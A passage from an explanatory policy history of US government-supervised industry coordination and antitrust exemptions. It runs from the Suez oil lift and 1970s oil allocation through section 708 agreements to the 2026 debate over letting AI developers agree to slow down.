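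Much of this oil would have arrived without the committee. Analytic Sciences estimates that about 52 million barrels moved under the emergency arrangements. Even if all of it had gone to Europe in those five months, it would have been about a ninth of what Europe received. The companies might also have arranged some of the exchanges separately. But that ninth was important, because without it deliveries would have fallen to roughly 80 per cent of Europe's needs.

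### The January price rise

On 3 January 1957, five weeks after the government activated the plan, Humble Oil raised the price it paid for crude oil in Texas by about 35 cents a barrel, and most of the industry quickly followed. Standard Oil of New Jersey owned 88 per cent of Humble.

Members of Congress received many complaints about fuel prices, and Senators Estes Kefauver and Joseph O'Mahoney began investigations. Two Senate subcommittees held joint hearings and published documents on the Emergency Committee and oil prices in *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (1957). Prices also rose in Europe, and the historian Shoshana Klebanoff concluded that the increases seriously weakened European economies by draining money from investment.

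Critics suspected that the committee had given the companies cover for a price rise. Its members had official permission to meet and discuss supplies, and a company that knows its rivals are short of oil can be more confident that they will match an increase. The increase also applied to far more oil than the emergency shipments, so buyers of domestic crude paid most of the cost. American wells produced about seven million barrels a day, while the Foundation expected the United States to provide at most 1.1 million extra barrels a day, both to supply Europe and to replace its own lost imports.

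If the companies did agree on prices, the plan gave them no protection, because the government had not requested that.

The other explanation for the higher prices is that oil was scarce. The world had lost more than a million barrels a day of Middle Eastern supply, and Europe was trying to replace much of it from America. Sellers would have raised their prices in these conditions even if they were competing. One company could have raised its price first and the others could have followed without any agreement, because each could see that demand had risen.

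Public policy caused some of the scarcity, however. State regulators limited how much oil American wells could produce, and the Texas Railroad Commission prolonged the shortage by being slow to raise its limits that winter. Companies could benefit from the shortage even if they had not conspired to create it.

In 1958 a federal grand jury in Alexandria, Virginia, indicted 29 companies, including Standard Oil of New Jersey, Socony Mobil, Shell and Gulf. Time's *Suez Aftermath* called it the first large criminal price-fixing case against the industry in more than 20 years. The trial took place in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 1960. Many people had expected it to last six months, but it took barely ten days.

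Time reported that the government's main evidence was a conversation in December 1956 between the presidents of Humble and Standard Oil of New Jersey about raising prices in Louisiana. The defence agreed that the companies had discussed prices but argued that a parent company could lawfully do so with its subsidiary.

The evidence of contact between real competitors was weaker. Prosecutors questioned a vice-president of Lion Oil about his telephone calls to other oil executives, and he said they had been arranging a duck hunt. Prosecutors also produced a telegram in which a Continental Oil executive wrote, after a long discussion of crude oil, that he had not yet heard from Proctor, an executive at Gulf. Continental said the remark about Proctor referred to the financing of a Canadian pipeline in which both companies had an interest.

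Judge Royce Savage acquitted all the companies before they presented a defence, and the government could not appeal. He said he had "an absolute conviction that the defendants are not guilty", which went further than finding the evidence insufficient.

The acquittal settled the criminal charge, but the trial did little to test whether the Emergency Committee's meetings had made it easier for the companies to raise prices together, because none of the evidence that Time described came from those meetings. The companies also never had to prove that scarcity explained the increase, because the prosecution failed first.

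Scarcity is still the better explanation. The government accused 29 companies, but only 15 took part in the plan, so at least 14 of the accused were outside it. The committee's meetings could not have been the only reason those companies raised their prices, although the largest companies might have learned enough there to lead the others. In the Socony-Vacuum case, by contrast, prosecutors could show that rivals had organised a buying programme and kept it going for months.

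Officials could have reduced the suspicion by making price restraint a condition of joining the plan. In 1917 the steelmakers had at least promised to charge the public and the Allies the same prices they charged the American government. The Suez plan set out which ships and cargoes companies could exchange, but it did not limit what they could charge.

The Emergency Committee's work ended on 31 July 1957, and the Foreign Petroleum Supply Committee went back to collecting statistics. Officials convened it again during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, but by October supplies were adequate and officials put its new plan on standby. In 1973 Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States, which then had to share out scarce oil at home as well as abroad.

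## Oil allocation in the 1970s

During the 1970s the federal government coordinated oil companies in two ways. In 1971 it let them agree among themselves how to bargain with the countries where they produced oil. After the Arab embargo of October 1973, it ordered them to share crude oil and fuel by formula.

### The clearance letters of 1971

Libya had shown the companies that it could force prices up if they bargained separately. In May and June 1970 its new military government ordered Occidental Petroleum, which depended on Libyan oil, to cut production from 680,000 to 500,000 barrels a day. Occidental's head, Armand Hammer, asked Exxon, then Standard Oil of New Jersey, for replacement oil at close to cost. Exxon offered only its normal price for outside buyers. Hammer then agreed to pay Libya 30 cents a barrel more, as Sampson recounts in *Libyan Ultimatum*. Other companies soon accepted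 similar terms.

Producers around the Persian Gulf demanded matching increases, and Libya cited those increases to ask for more. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) called for a new round of talks in January 1971.

On 11 January representatives of 23 oil companies met in the New York offices of John McCloy, a lawyer who represented most of the large American ones. An official from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and James Akins, the State Department's oil expert, waited in an anteroom. Over the next three days the two officials referred drafts of the companies' agreements to Washington. Richard McLaren, who ran the Antitrust Division, then gave McCloy clearance in a business review letter.

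The government issued further letters as new crises arose. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, these letters allowed the companies to pool production, agree on a price structure and negotiate jointly. The companies had to report to the Justice Department through McCloy, who was their lawyer and also monitored their discussions for the government.

Relying on the first letter, the companies told OPEC that they would negotiate only a settlement with all the producing countries at once, and they signed a secret agreement to protect one another in Libya. No company would settle there without the others' consent, and if Libya ordered one to cut production, the rest would share the loss in fixed proportions. Companies with oil in the Persian Gulf would help make up the shortfall, which was the kind of help Hammer had wanted the previous summer.

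The oil companies received antitrust clearance only after talks in Tehran had begun. The talks opened on 12 January and broke off after two hours, according to the GAO's *Issues Related To Foreign Sources Of Oil For The United States* (1974), a review by Congress's audit office. Under Secretary of State John Irwin flew to Iran to see the Shah and reported in a *Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Irwin)* that he had asked for patience. He explained that the companies had received "certain limited assurances" on antitrust only on 15 January, so they had not had time to exchange information or prepare a joint position.

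The Shah rejected a single settlement. He told Irwin that Iran and its neighbours could not make Libya accept moderate terms, and that he would regard it as bad faith if the companies refused to sign without Libya. The American ambassador then recommended separate talks, which undermined the companies' position a few days after the government had cleared their plan for one negotiation. McLaren warned McCloy that the clearance covered only that plan. The companies nevertheless sent one team to Tehran and another to Tripoli.

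### What joint bargaining achieved

According to GAO, the Tehran agreement of 14 February raised the posted price, the official price on which companies paid tax, by 35 cents a barrel. The agreement also raised the tax rate from 50 to 55 per cent. In return, the Gulf countries promised five years of stable terms. Libya settled on 2 April for a posted price of $3.45 including premiums, roughly 90 cents more than before.

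McCloy told the Justice Department that the cost was "extremely high" but that by standing together the companies had been able to resist OPEC's threats. The companies later told the State Department that the sharing agreement had worked as insurance and had helped one small producer, Bunker Hunt, resist Libyan demands. But the five-year price agreement lasted less than three years. In October 1973 the Gulf countries broke off new talks and raised the price by about 66 per cent on their own.

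The companies might still have done worse if they had negotiated separately. Demand for oil was rising, and Europe could not easily replace Libyan supplies. The Saudi oil minister reminded Exxon's negotiator that the companies could not withstand a shutdown, and buyers who cannot stop buying have little leverage even when they negotiate together.

The companies were not very united either. According to another State Department *Editorial Note*, the independents told Akins in London that they had joined the larger companies "to save their skins". They feared that the larger companies, which depended more on the Gulf, would sacrifice them in Libya. Some executives suspected that Standard Oil of California and Texaco, two of the large companies, did not mind higher Libyan prices because these hurt the independents more.

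The companies could also recover some of the cost from their customers. In January 1972, Exxon's chairman told officials that the company would try to pass on Venezuela's latest price increases, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A buyer that can pass on a higher price has less reason to resist it, especially if its competitors must pay it too. Nobody in McCloy's office represented drivers and factories, which had the strongest interest in cheap oil.

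The permission also encouraged further plans. At the same meeting, the head of Continental Oil called for the United States, foreign oil companies and consuming countries to act together to stop Libya's sales of oil from fields it had taken from British Petroleum. Irwin suggested a standing advisory group of oil executives. The executives hesitated, partly because antitrust law might apply to a formal group. McCloy and Akins later agreed to keep it informal.

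### The Senate investigation

Congress had no regular way to check any of this. The Defense Production Act would have required the Attorney General to report to Congress at least every three months on how the agreement affected competition, as *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* points out in its account of the 1954 Iranian consortium. A clearance letter required no such report. The government also kept the letters and the sharing agreement secret, and in 1971 it refused a *New York Times* request for them.

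In 1973 a public interest group sued to obtain the letters. Warren Clark, a State Department official, warned colleagues that publication could provoke Libya. But he also wrote that the letters had sanctioned "a strengthening of the international cartel" of seven large companies. A Senate subcommittee on multinational corporations had just begun work, and Clark thought its members would "fry the State Department" if they learned that it had classified the letters to protect a cartel. He recommended that the department cite only the companies' commercial information as grounds for secrecy. His superiors instead told the Justice Department that releasing the letters could damage national security.

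Senator Frank Church's subcommittee published the sharing agreement during its 1974 hearings, despite strong protests from the State Department. It also published the negotiators' cables, which showed how quickly the common front had split. Libya had known of the agreement by March 1973, so after that, secrecy mainly kept it from Americans.

According to the subcommittee's history, American policy had contributed to the companies' weakness. The government had restricted oil imports since the 1950s, partly to encourage domestic production that could replace foreign oil in an emergency. Americans paid more for oil as a result, but by the Tehran talks of 1971 the country had no spare capacity it could use quickly.

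### Sharing oil by federal order

Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act in November 1973, a month after the embargo began. The Act required the President to allocate crude oil and fuel, control their prices, and preserve independent refiners and fuel sellers. Oil was already scarce before the embargo, and large companies had begun to cut off supplies to some of these independents.

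Officials began by freezing business relationships. A company that had supplied a petrol station in a given month of 1972 had to keep supplying it in the same month of later years. If the supplier had less petrol than before, it generally cut deliveries to its ordinary customers by the same percentage. Farms, emergency services and some other users had priority, and states could direct a small share of the fuel to cases of hardship. For crude oil, the rules froze the relationships that existed on 1 December 1973.

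This protected a station whose supplier wanted to drop it, but it also made it hard to shift fuel to where demand had grown. Suppose a city and a seaside resort each used 100 truckloads of petrol a month in 1972, and each now receives 90. The city has grown and needs 110, while the resort needs only 60 because tourists are staying at home. Together they receive 180 truckloads and need only 170, but the city is 20 short and the resort has 30 to spare.

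Early in 1974 officials also made refiners with more crude oil than average sell some to refiners with less. At first the seller could charge little more than the average cost of all its crude. A company that imported a barrel for $11 might therefore have to sell it to a competitor for $8, so it could do better by leaving the barrel abroad, even though the country was short of oil. Officials soon required only the 15 largest refiners to sell.

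The refiners had not agreed to these sales, and they did not need to meet, because each could report its figures to the government and receive an instruction. In 1971, by contrast, the companies had written the terms themselves and could change them when the talks went badly. But the order required officials to find a formula that suited hundreds of different businesses, and each business had a reason to lobby for one that favored it.

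### How an entitlement worked

From 1973 the government also held down the price of "old" oil, roughly the amount that an American field had produced in 1972. Imported oil and most oil from new American wells sold at market prices, so a refiner with access to old oil could have much lower costs than a competitor that relied on imports.

In November 1974 officials introduced the entitlements programme to even out these costs. A refiner needed one entitlement for every barrel of old oil it used. The government gave refiners entitlements in proportion to all the crude oil they processed, and those with too few had to buy more from those with a surplus.

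Suppose old oil costs $5 a barrel and other oil costs $11. Two refiners each process 100,000 barrels a day, and old oil makes up 40 per cent of the national supply. Each refiner therefore receives 40,000 entitlements. The price of an entitlement is $6, the difference in price between a barrel of old oil and a barrel of other oil.

| | Refiner with much old oil | Refiner with little old oil |
|---|---|---|
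| Old oil, at $5 | 60,000 barrels | 20,000 barrels |
| Other oil, at $11 | 40,000 barrels | 80,000 barrels |
| Cost of the oil | $740,000 | $980,000 |
| Entitlements needed | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Entitlements received | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Trade in entitlements | Pays $120,000 | Receives $120,000 |
| Final cost per barrel | $8.60 | $8.60 |

The programme removed the difference in costs, but it also subsidised imports. If either refiner imports one more barrel for $11, it receives another 0.4 of an entitlement, worth $2.40. The barrel costs the refiner only $8.60, although the country still pays a foreign producer $11. An American company that could pump another barrel of old oil for $7 would leave it in the ground, because it could charge only $5. Importing a barrel instead would cost the country $4 more.

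Small refiners received extra entitlements. If a plant processing 10,000 barrels a day received 1,000 more than its normal share, it would gain $6,000 a day, or 60 cents a barrel. Other refiners in effect paid for this, since the extra entitlements left fewer for them. Some investors built small, simple refineries largely to collect the subsidy.

### Queues, winners and losers

Drivers queued for petrol in early 1974 and again in 1979, when the Iranian revolution reduced supplies. In the last week of February 1974, the American Automobile Association found that a fifth of the stations it surveyed had no petrol. In 1979 the queues were worst in California in May and around the cities of the north-east in June. That year officials replaced 1972 with a more recent base period for allocating petrol, but they could not predict from any base period where people would drive during a shortage.

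Allocation did not cause the loss of foreign oil, and the price controls alone could have produced queues. A driver who waits 20 minutes to save $2 on a tank of petrol under a price ceiling is in effect earning $6 an hour. Anyone who values their time at more than that would be better off paying the market price. The seller would also receive that higher price, while nobody receives the time a driver loses in a queue.

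In 1980 federal price rules made some Chevron stations in California charge less than their neighbours, so drivers could either queue for cheap petrol or pay more elsewhere to avoid the wait. In a 1985 study, Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie used these choices to estimate how much drivers valued their time, and found values broadly similar to wages. In a 1987 study of both of the decade's petrol shortages, H. E. Frech and William Lee estimated that California suffered a loss beyond the time spent queuing, because petrol was much scarcer in some areas than in others.

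The largest transfers were between businesses. In *The Economics and Politics of Oil Price Regulation* (1981), Joseph Kalt estimated that by 1980 the controls were costing American oil producers tens of billions of dollars a year. Consumers received part of this money through lower fuel prices, but refiners kept much of it. Kalt put the losses that benefited no one at a few billion dollars a year. The transfers were much larger than these losses, which helps to explain why companies fought so hard over the rules.

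Supporters of allocation could reply that it had purposes besides efficiency. In a free market, a large company might have kept scarce crude for its own refineries and stations, and competitors that closed might not have reopened when supplies recovered. Freezing supply relationships also gave remote towns a supplier when a more profitable market was closer to the refinery. Without entitlements, East Coast refiners that relied on imports would have struggled to compete with inland refiners that had cheap old oil.

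The first two arguments are good for a short emergency, but the third applies only because the government was controlling the price of old oil. The controls also lasted long after the embargo ended in March 1974. President Ronald Reagan removed the remaining controls in January 1981, and the Act expired that September. The Energy Information Administration counted 324 American refineries at the start of 1981 and 223 four years later. Some of the refineries that closed would have done so anyway because demand for oil had fallen, but many were small plants that had depended on the subsidy.

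### The International Energy Agency

During the embargo the oil companies also had to decide which countries would go short. They redirected their tankers to spread the loss fairly evenly, so the countries that Arab producers had singled out did not bear all of it. Exxon, for example, had the means to do this because its computers in New York followed the movements of 500 tankers, as Sampson describes. But this left private companies, under pressure from both buyers and sellers, to decide how much oil each country received.

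In November 1974 the United States and other oil-importing countries agreed on rules for sharing the loss in any future oil shortage, through a new International Energy Agency in Paris. The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Available to the President to Respond to a Severe Energy* (1982) lists the members' main obligations: to hold emergency reserves, prepare to reduce demand, share oil in a crisis and exchange information about the market. Members could activate the emergency system only if one country or the whole group lost at least 7 per cent of its supply.

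Suppose two countries each normally use 1,000 barrels a day, and a crisis cuts their combined supply from 2,000 barrels to 1,800. Each must reduce its consumption by 7 per cent, to 930, and take 30 barrels a day from its reserves. Each therefore has a right to 900 barrels of new supply. If 950 are on their way to the first country and 850 to the second, the first must give up 50.

The Agency still needed the companies to move the oil. They would report their planned shipments, and experts they lent to the Agency would help its staff match countries that had too much oil with those that had too little. Companies would first offer to redirect cargoes voluntarily, and governments could order them to if the offers fell short. American companies took part under a voluntary agreement that required the Attorney General's approval. In July 1979 Congress examined how they had used it in a hearing,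 *Antitrust exemptions for international energy program participants* (1979).

The Agency tested the system in 1976 and several times afterwards. These exercises could show whether the messages and calculations worked, but not whether a company or country would give up real oil while prices were rising.

In 1979 the group's overall shortage stayed below 7 per cent. Sweden asked for help, arguing that its own losses were large enough to qualify, but the Agency did not activate the system. In March members promised to reduce their demand by about two million barrels a day, with no penalty for failing. Countries and companies instead hurried to build stocks, and oil prices more than doubled. In May the United States used its entitlements programme to pay importers of heating oil an extra $5 a barrel, which angered European governments competing for the same cargoes.

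The shortage had been too small to trigger sharing but large enough to start a damaging scramble for oil. A lower trigger might have helped, but it would also have made governments redirect trade more often. In 1984, members instead chose to prepare for early, coordinated releases from their reserves.

They used this approach after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the world lost more than four million barrels of oil a day. Saudi Arabia and other producers replaced most of the loss over the following months. On 17 January 1991, as the air war against Iraq began, the Agency activated a plan to supply 2.5 million barrels a day, mostly from reserves. The price of oil fell by about a third that day. The plan may have reassured traders, but the early success of the bombing and the survival of the Saudi oilfields also reassured them.

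In March and April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, members agreed to release more than 180 million barrels in total. They again left buyers and sellers to decide where the oil went. A government can sell oil from its own reserve, or lower the amount companies must store, without asking competitors to discuss their cargoes.

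## The supervision rules of 1975 and how they have been used

In December 1975 Congress wrote into law how the government must supervise voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act. Until then, officials had largely set their own rules for groups such as the oil committees of the 1950s. The new version of section 708 required public notice, transcripts and a written finding by the Attorney General before competitors could carry out an agreement. Congress has since amended the section, and the government has used it for shipping, for medical supplies in 2020 and for nuclear fuel since 2025.

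### Why Congress rewrote the law

The Senate Banking Committee thought the old section was "open-ended" and did too little to protect the public. In its July 1975 report, part of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *12/16/75 S1537 Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* (1975), the committee complained that the law had no procedure for judging whether the country needed an agreement or whether it had worked. The same worry had led Congress to restrict new agreements in 1955. Congress lifted that restriction in 1969 without adding safeguards, and by 1975 American oil companies were relying on the section to work with the new International Energy Agency.

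Most of the executive branch disliked the bill. The Justice Department said the safeguards mainly put its usual practice into law, but it did not want to have to send someone to almost every meeting. The Defense Department feared that requiring a "direct threat" would prevent it from planning before a threat existed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported the bill, which gave it a larger role. No agency recommended a veto, and President Gerald Ford signed the bill on 16 December.

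The final law was milder than the Senate committee's bill, which would have let the FTC block an agreement and would have put consumer representatives in the groups that drafted one. Under the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* (1975), the FTC only advises the Attorney General on whether to approve an agreement, and outsiders can submit written views and attend meetings unless officials close them.

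### From a threat to an agreement

Under the current U.S. Code, the President must first find a possible "direct threat" to the country's defence or its preparedness programmes. The President can then delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, the sponsor. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's permission to approach them.

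The sponsor must also have published rules for making and carrying out agreements, and must publish any new rules at least 30 days before they take effect. The companies then draft the agreement at meetings that the sponsor or a delegate chairs. The Justice Department and the FTC must both attend. The sponsor announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, and the chair sends both agencies a verbatim transcript.

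Two officials must approve the finished agreement. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that its purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" by a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement, and must publish that finding. In the 1950s the law gave the Attorney General no test to apply.

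The test compares an agreement with its alternatives, but it does not weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. If two plans would each get enough masks to hospitals, and only one lets the makers see each other's prices, the Attorney General cannot approve that one. But if it is the only plan that would work, the Attorney General can approve it even if the harm is severe.

Each plan of action needs the same approvals. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. Companies must keep records and let the sponsor, the Justice Department and the FTC inspect them. Either the sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time after consulting the other and the FTC. The agreement expires after five years unless both officials repeat their findings.

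### What the defence covers

A company that follows this procedure has a defence against civil and criminal cases under the federal antitrust laws and similar state laws. The company must prove that it complied with section 708 and its regulations and kept to the agreement's terms. If it was carrying out an agreement, it must also show that the agreement specified its action or that the action was within the agreement's scope.

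The defence also requires that the President or the sponsor "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. It fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. Once officials end or change an agreement, the company loses protection for anything it later does outside the new terms.

Suppose five mask makers have an approved plan under which each reports its stocks to an official and ships masks where the official directs. A hospital that receives too few masks sues them. A maker that followed the directions has a good defence, but it would not protect two makers that privately agreed on a price, because the plan did not cover prices. If the official stopped supervising the plan, all five could lose the defence even if they had followed every instruction. Companies therefore have a strong reason to make sure the government keeps supervising.

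Much of this wording comes from the *Defense Production Act Extension and Amendments of 1991*. The 1975 version protected companies that acted in good faith and fully complied with the rules. The 1991 law dropped "good faith" and added the requirement of active supervision, the explicit burden of proof and the rule about unlawful purpose. It also gave companies a defence against breach-of-contract suits if an emergency action under an agreement was the main reason they broke the contract.

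A 1991 change may have narrowed the defence. The earlier text covered any "act or omission to act", but the new text refers only to "action". Another clause still mentions omissions, so it is unclear whether Congress meant to remove protection for competitors who agree not to do something.

Congress also made the process less open to the public. Since 1991, officials have been able to withhold transcripts to protect confidential business information, whereas the 1975 law mainly let them do so to protect official secrets. In 2009, Congress let officials hold their initial consultations with companies without following the federal law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership.

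The 2009 amendments also made agreements easier to use by extending their term from two years to five and allowing them to serve the "national defense" in general. The 1975 law had tied them to preparedness programmes and to expanding supply beyond essential civilian needs. Congress has gradually widened the Act's meaning of national defence to include natural disasters and other emergencies (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023).

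### Separate rules for oil

Six days after Ford signed the 1975 amendments, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act set separate rules for companies helping the International Energy Agency. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*, resembles section 708 but allows talks with foreign companies and governments.

| | Section 708 | Oil rules |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | National defence, including many civilian emergencies | The Agency's emergency oil measures |
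| Who chairs drafting meetings | The sponsor or a delegate | A full-time federal employee, except at the Agency's own meetings |
| Contacts outside meetings | Companies keep records related to carrying out the agreement | Someone must keep a full record of every relevant communication |
| Actions protected | Those specified in the agreement or within its scope | Those specified in it or within its "reasonable contemplation" |
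| What a plaintiff can show to defeat the defence | A purpose of violating the antitrust laws | A purpose of injuring competition |

An oil plan must describe the kinds of action companies may take, as specifically as is reasonable at the time the Attorney General approves it. This is a sensible compromise, because nobody can list in advance the cargoes that companies will need to redirect in a crisis. For one category of company activity, the defence in new plans normally applies only after Congress has had 90 days to consider the plan, and Congress can pass a resolution to block it.

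### Ships and medical supplies

The FTC illustrates the purpose of section 708 with the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which dates from 1997. Under it, shipping companies promise to provide ships and related services if the military needs them, and in return they get priority for the military's peacetime cargo. A separate agreement covers tankers. Both agreements let officials settle the terms before the ships are needed.

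The government had no such agreement for medical supplies when COVID-19 reached the United States. On 27 March 2020 President Donald Trump gave the health and homeland security secretaries the power to arrange one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the homeland security department, held a public meeting on a draft in May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. It was open to companies that made or distributed protective equipment, drugs and other medical supplies.

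The first plan of action, for masks, gowns and other protective equipment, followed on 7 December, more than eight months after Trump's order. Hospitals had been badly short of this equipment in the spring. Americans began receiving the COVID-19 vaccine a week after the plan came out. FEMA completed plans for test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases in May 2021, and a sixth plan, for transporting medical supplies, that October.

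Companies did cooperate before the voluntary agreement, but mostly with weaker protection. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days. On 4 April, more than four months before the agreement, the Department issued a clearance letter to five large medical distributors, among them McKesson and Cardinal Health, that were working with FEMA to bring in supplies and send them where they were needed most. The letter did not stop private plaintiffs from suing, which the agreement would have made much harder.

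The agreement therefore cannot have helped with the worst shortages of 2020. It may have been more useful in later waves, or as preparation for another pandemic. To measure its contribution, a researcher would need to know which deliveries companies changed because of the plans, and whether they could have changed them under the April letter.

### Nuclear fuel and munitions

In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek agreements with American nuclear companies, partly so that they could buy enriched uranium together. The Department announced a consortium in August and published its rules three days later. The Department's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025) cites the country's dependence on foreign uranium and the growing demand for electricity, including from AI data centres.

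The Energy Department handled two of the legal steps rather loosely. It said Trump had "effectively made" the required finding of a threat when he signed the order. It also decided that the matter was too urgent to invite comments before issuing its rules, so it accepted comments during the 30 days before the rules took effect. The Defense Department had worried in 1975 that the threat requirement would prevent advance planning, but fifty years later the Energy Department accepted an order about fuel supplies and reactors as meeting it.

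The public then had one week to comment on the draft agreement, from 17 to 24 November, according to the Department of Energy's *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025). On 23 April 2026, eleven months after Trump's order, the Justice Department published its approval of a revised agreement and the related plans of action. The Department of Energy (2026) announced the same day that the consortium was starting a campaign called "Nuclear Dominance — 3 by 33" to secure the country's supply of nuclear fuel.

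Another use of the rules began in June 2026, when Trump found that limited production capacity and fragile supply chains threatened the supply of munitions. His determination in the Federal Register (2026) let the Secretary of War arrange agreements among suppliers. The determination did not create an agreement, and the Pentagon still needed the Attorney General's permission to consult companies about one.

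Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said he had pushed for this for nine months. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes him as saying that agreements would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude". That description of section 708 is careless. The section protects only supervised actions within an agreement's terms, so a supplier that took him literally could end up in court without a defence.

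### Too slow, or too friendly to large firms?

Officials predicted in 1975 that the procedure would be burdensome, and the medical agreement shows they were right. But the statute's waiting periods explain little of the delay. An agency that already has rules must wait ten days before approaching companies and give seven days' notice of a meeting, 17 days in total. FEMA had had rules since 1981, yet its agreement took 143 days. Most of that time presumably went into drafting, consultation and review. Halving the waiting periods would have saved about nine days.

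Preparing agreements in advance, as the military has done with ships, would save much more time. This suits emergencies officials can foresee, such as another pandemic. An eleven-month procedure is tolerable for problems that take years to solve, such as a lack of uranium enrichment plants. Officials facing an unexpected shortage will probably still turn first to clearance letters or binding orders.

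The complaint about large firms is harder to test because the nuclear plans took effect only in April 2026, too recently to tell whether they have raised prices or kept out competitors. Section 708 requires the participating companies to be "reasonably representative" of their industry, so officials cannot invite only the largest ones. But it does not require a place for the industry's customers, and a small company or consumer group would have struggled to study the nuclear agreement and write a useful response in a week. The Department of Energy also invited the public to a consortium meeting at the offices of NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association. Meeting there did not help the consortium look independent of the industry, though the location proves little, especially since people could join online.

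The safeguards are better at catching secret deals than at limiting this kind of influence. A transcript is much more likely to show that two companies discussed prices than that everyone in the room overlooked a cheaper process owned by someone who was not there. Officials in the wartime rubber programme neglected alcohol in much the same way. An official who chairs a meeting under section 708 could face the same problem, and would need independent engineers, or advice from companies outside the agreement, to notice it.

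## What the record is said to show about AI safety agreements

Officials have mostly used section 708 to help companies supply more of something, such as ships, masks or reactor fuel. In 2026 the leading AI developers wanted permission to slow down together. Supporters and opponents of an exemption both cite history, but much of it concerns sharing information or setting standards, which is weaker evidence about a joint slowdown.

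### How the dispute began

OpenAI had promised a limited version of this years earlier. Its charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead points out that the other company would presumably have to consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output. The charter's conditions are so vague that this may never happen.

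Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in mid-2026. In an essay on AI systems that might design their own successors, it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". Felstead contrasts this with a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow.

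On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. According to the Associated Press, Amodei recognised the antitrust problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' talks. OpenAI asked Congress whether such coordination would be lawful, and Law360 reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption.

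The first official reaction was hostile. Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption set off all his "alarm bells". He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set the policy (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging".

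On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paid subscribers across the country. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they claim that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

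The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their case therefore depends on showing that the four companies agreed with one another. Elbert Gary's dinners for steel executives raised a similar difficulty, because his guests announced their plans to one another but promised nothing. Four public statements on one day suggest a shared view, but they do not show that any company committed to a particular delay.

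### The exemption in Congress

Members of Congress had started work on a narrower exemption before Amodei's essay. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed one in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On 13 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted a similar amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table (Congressional Record, 2026), which left it pending without a vote. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill.

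Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill on 23 July, and Latta and a Democratic colleague introduced it in the House. In late August the House version was still in the Judiciary Committee, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and help each other with listed dangers, including AI that helps build weapons, escapes human control or falls into the hands of a foreign adversary. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, provided they first notified the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing. The bill came ten days after a July amendment that protected only exchanges of information about coordinating a delay, not the agreement to delay itself.

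If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that their only purpose, apart from an "insubstantial part", was to reduce the listed risks. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove this, or if the delay was likely to increase AI risks overall.

The sponsors emphasised Chinese espionage. They said in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the bill explicitly prohibited price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. The bill itself applies those prohibitions only to the sharing of information and assistance. A price agreement would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but a boycott is a harder case. If the companies that joined a pause stopped supplying computing power to a developer that refused to join, they could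 argue that they were limiting dangerous development, even though they were also cutting off a competitor.

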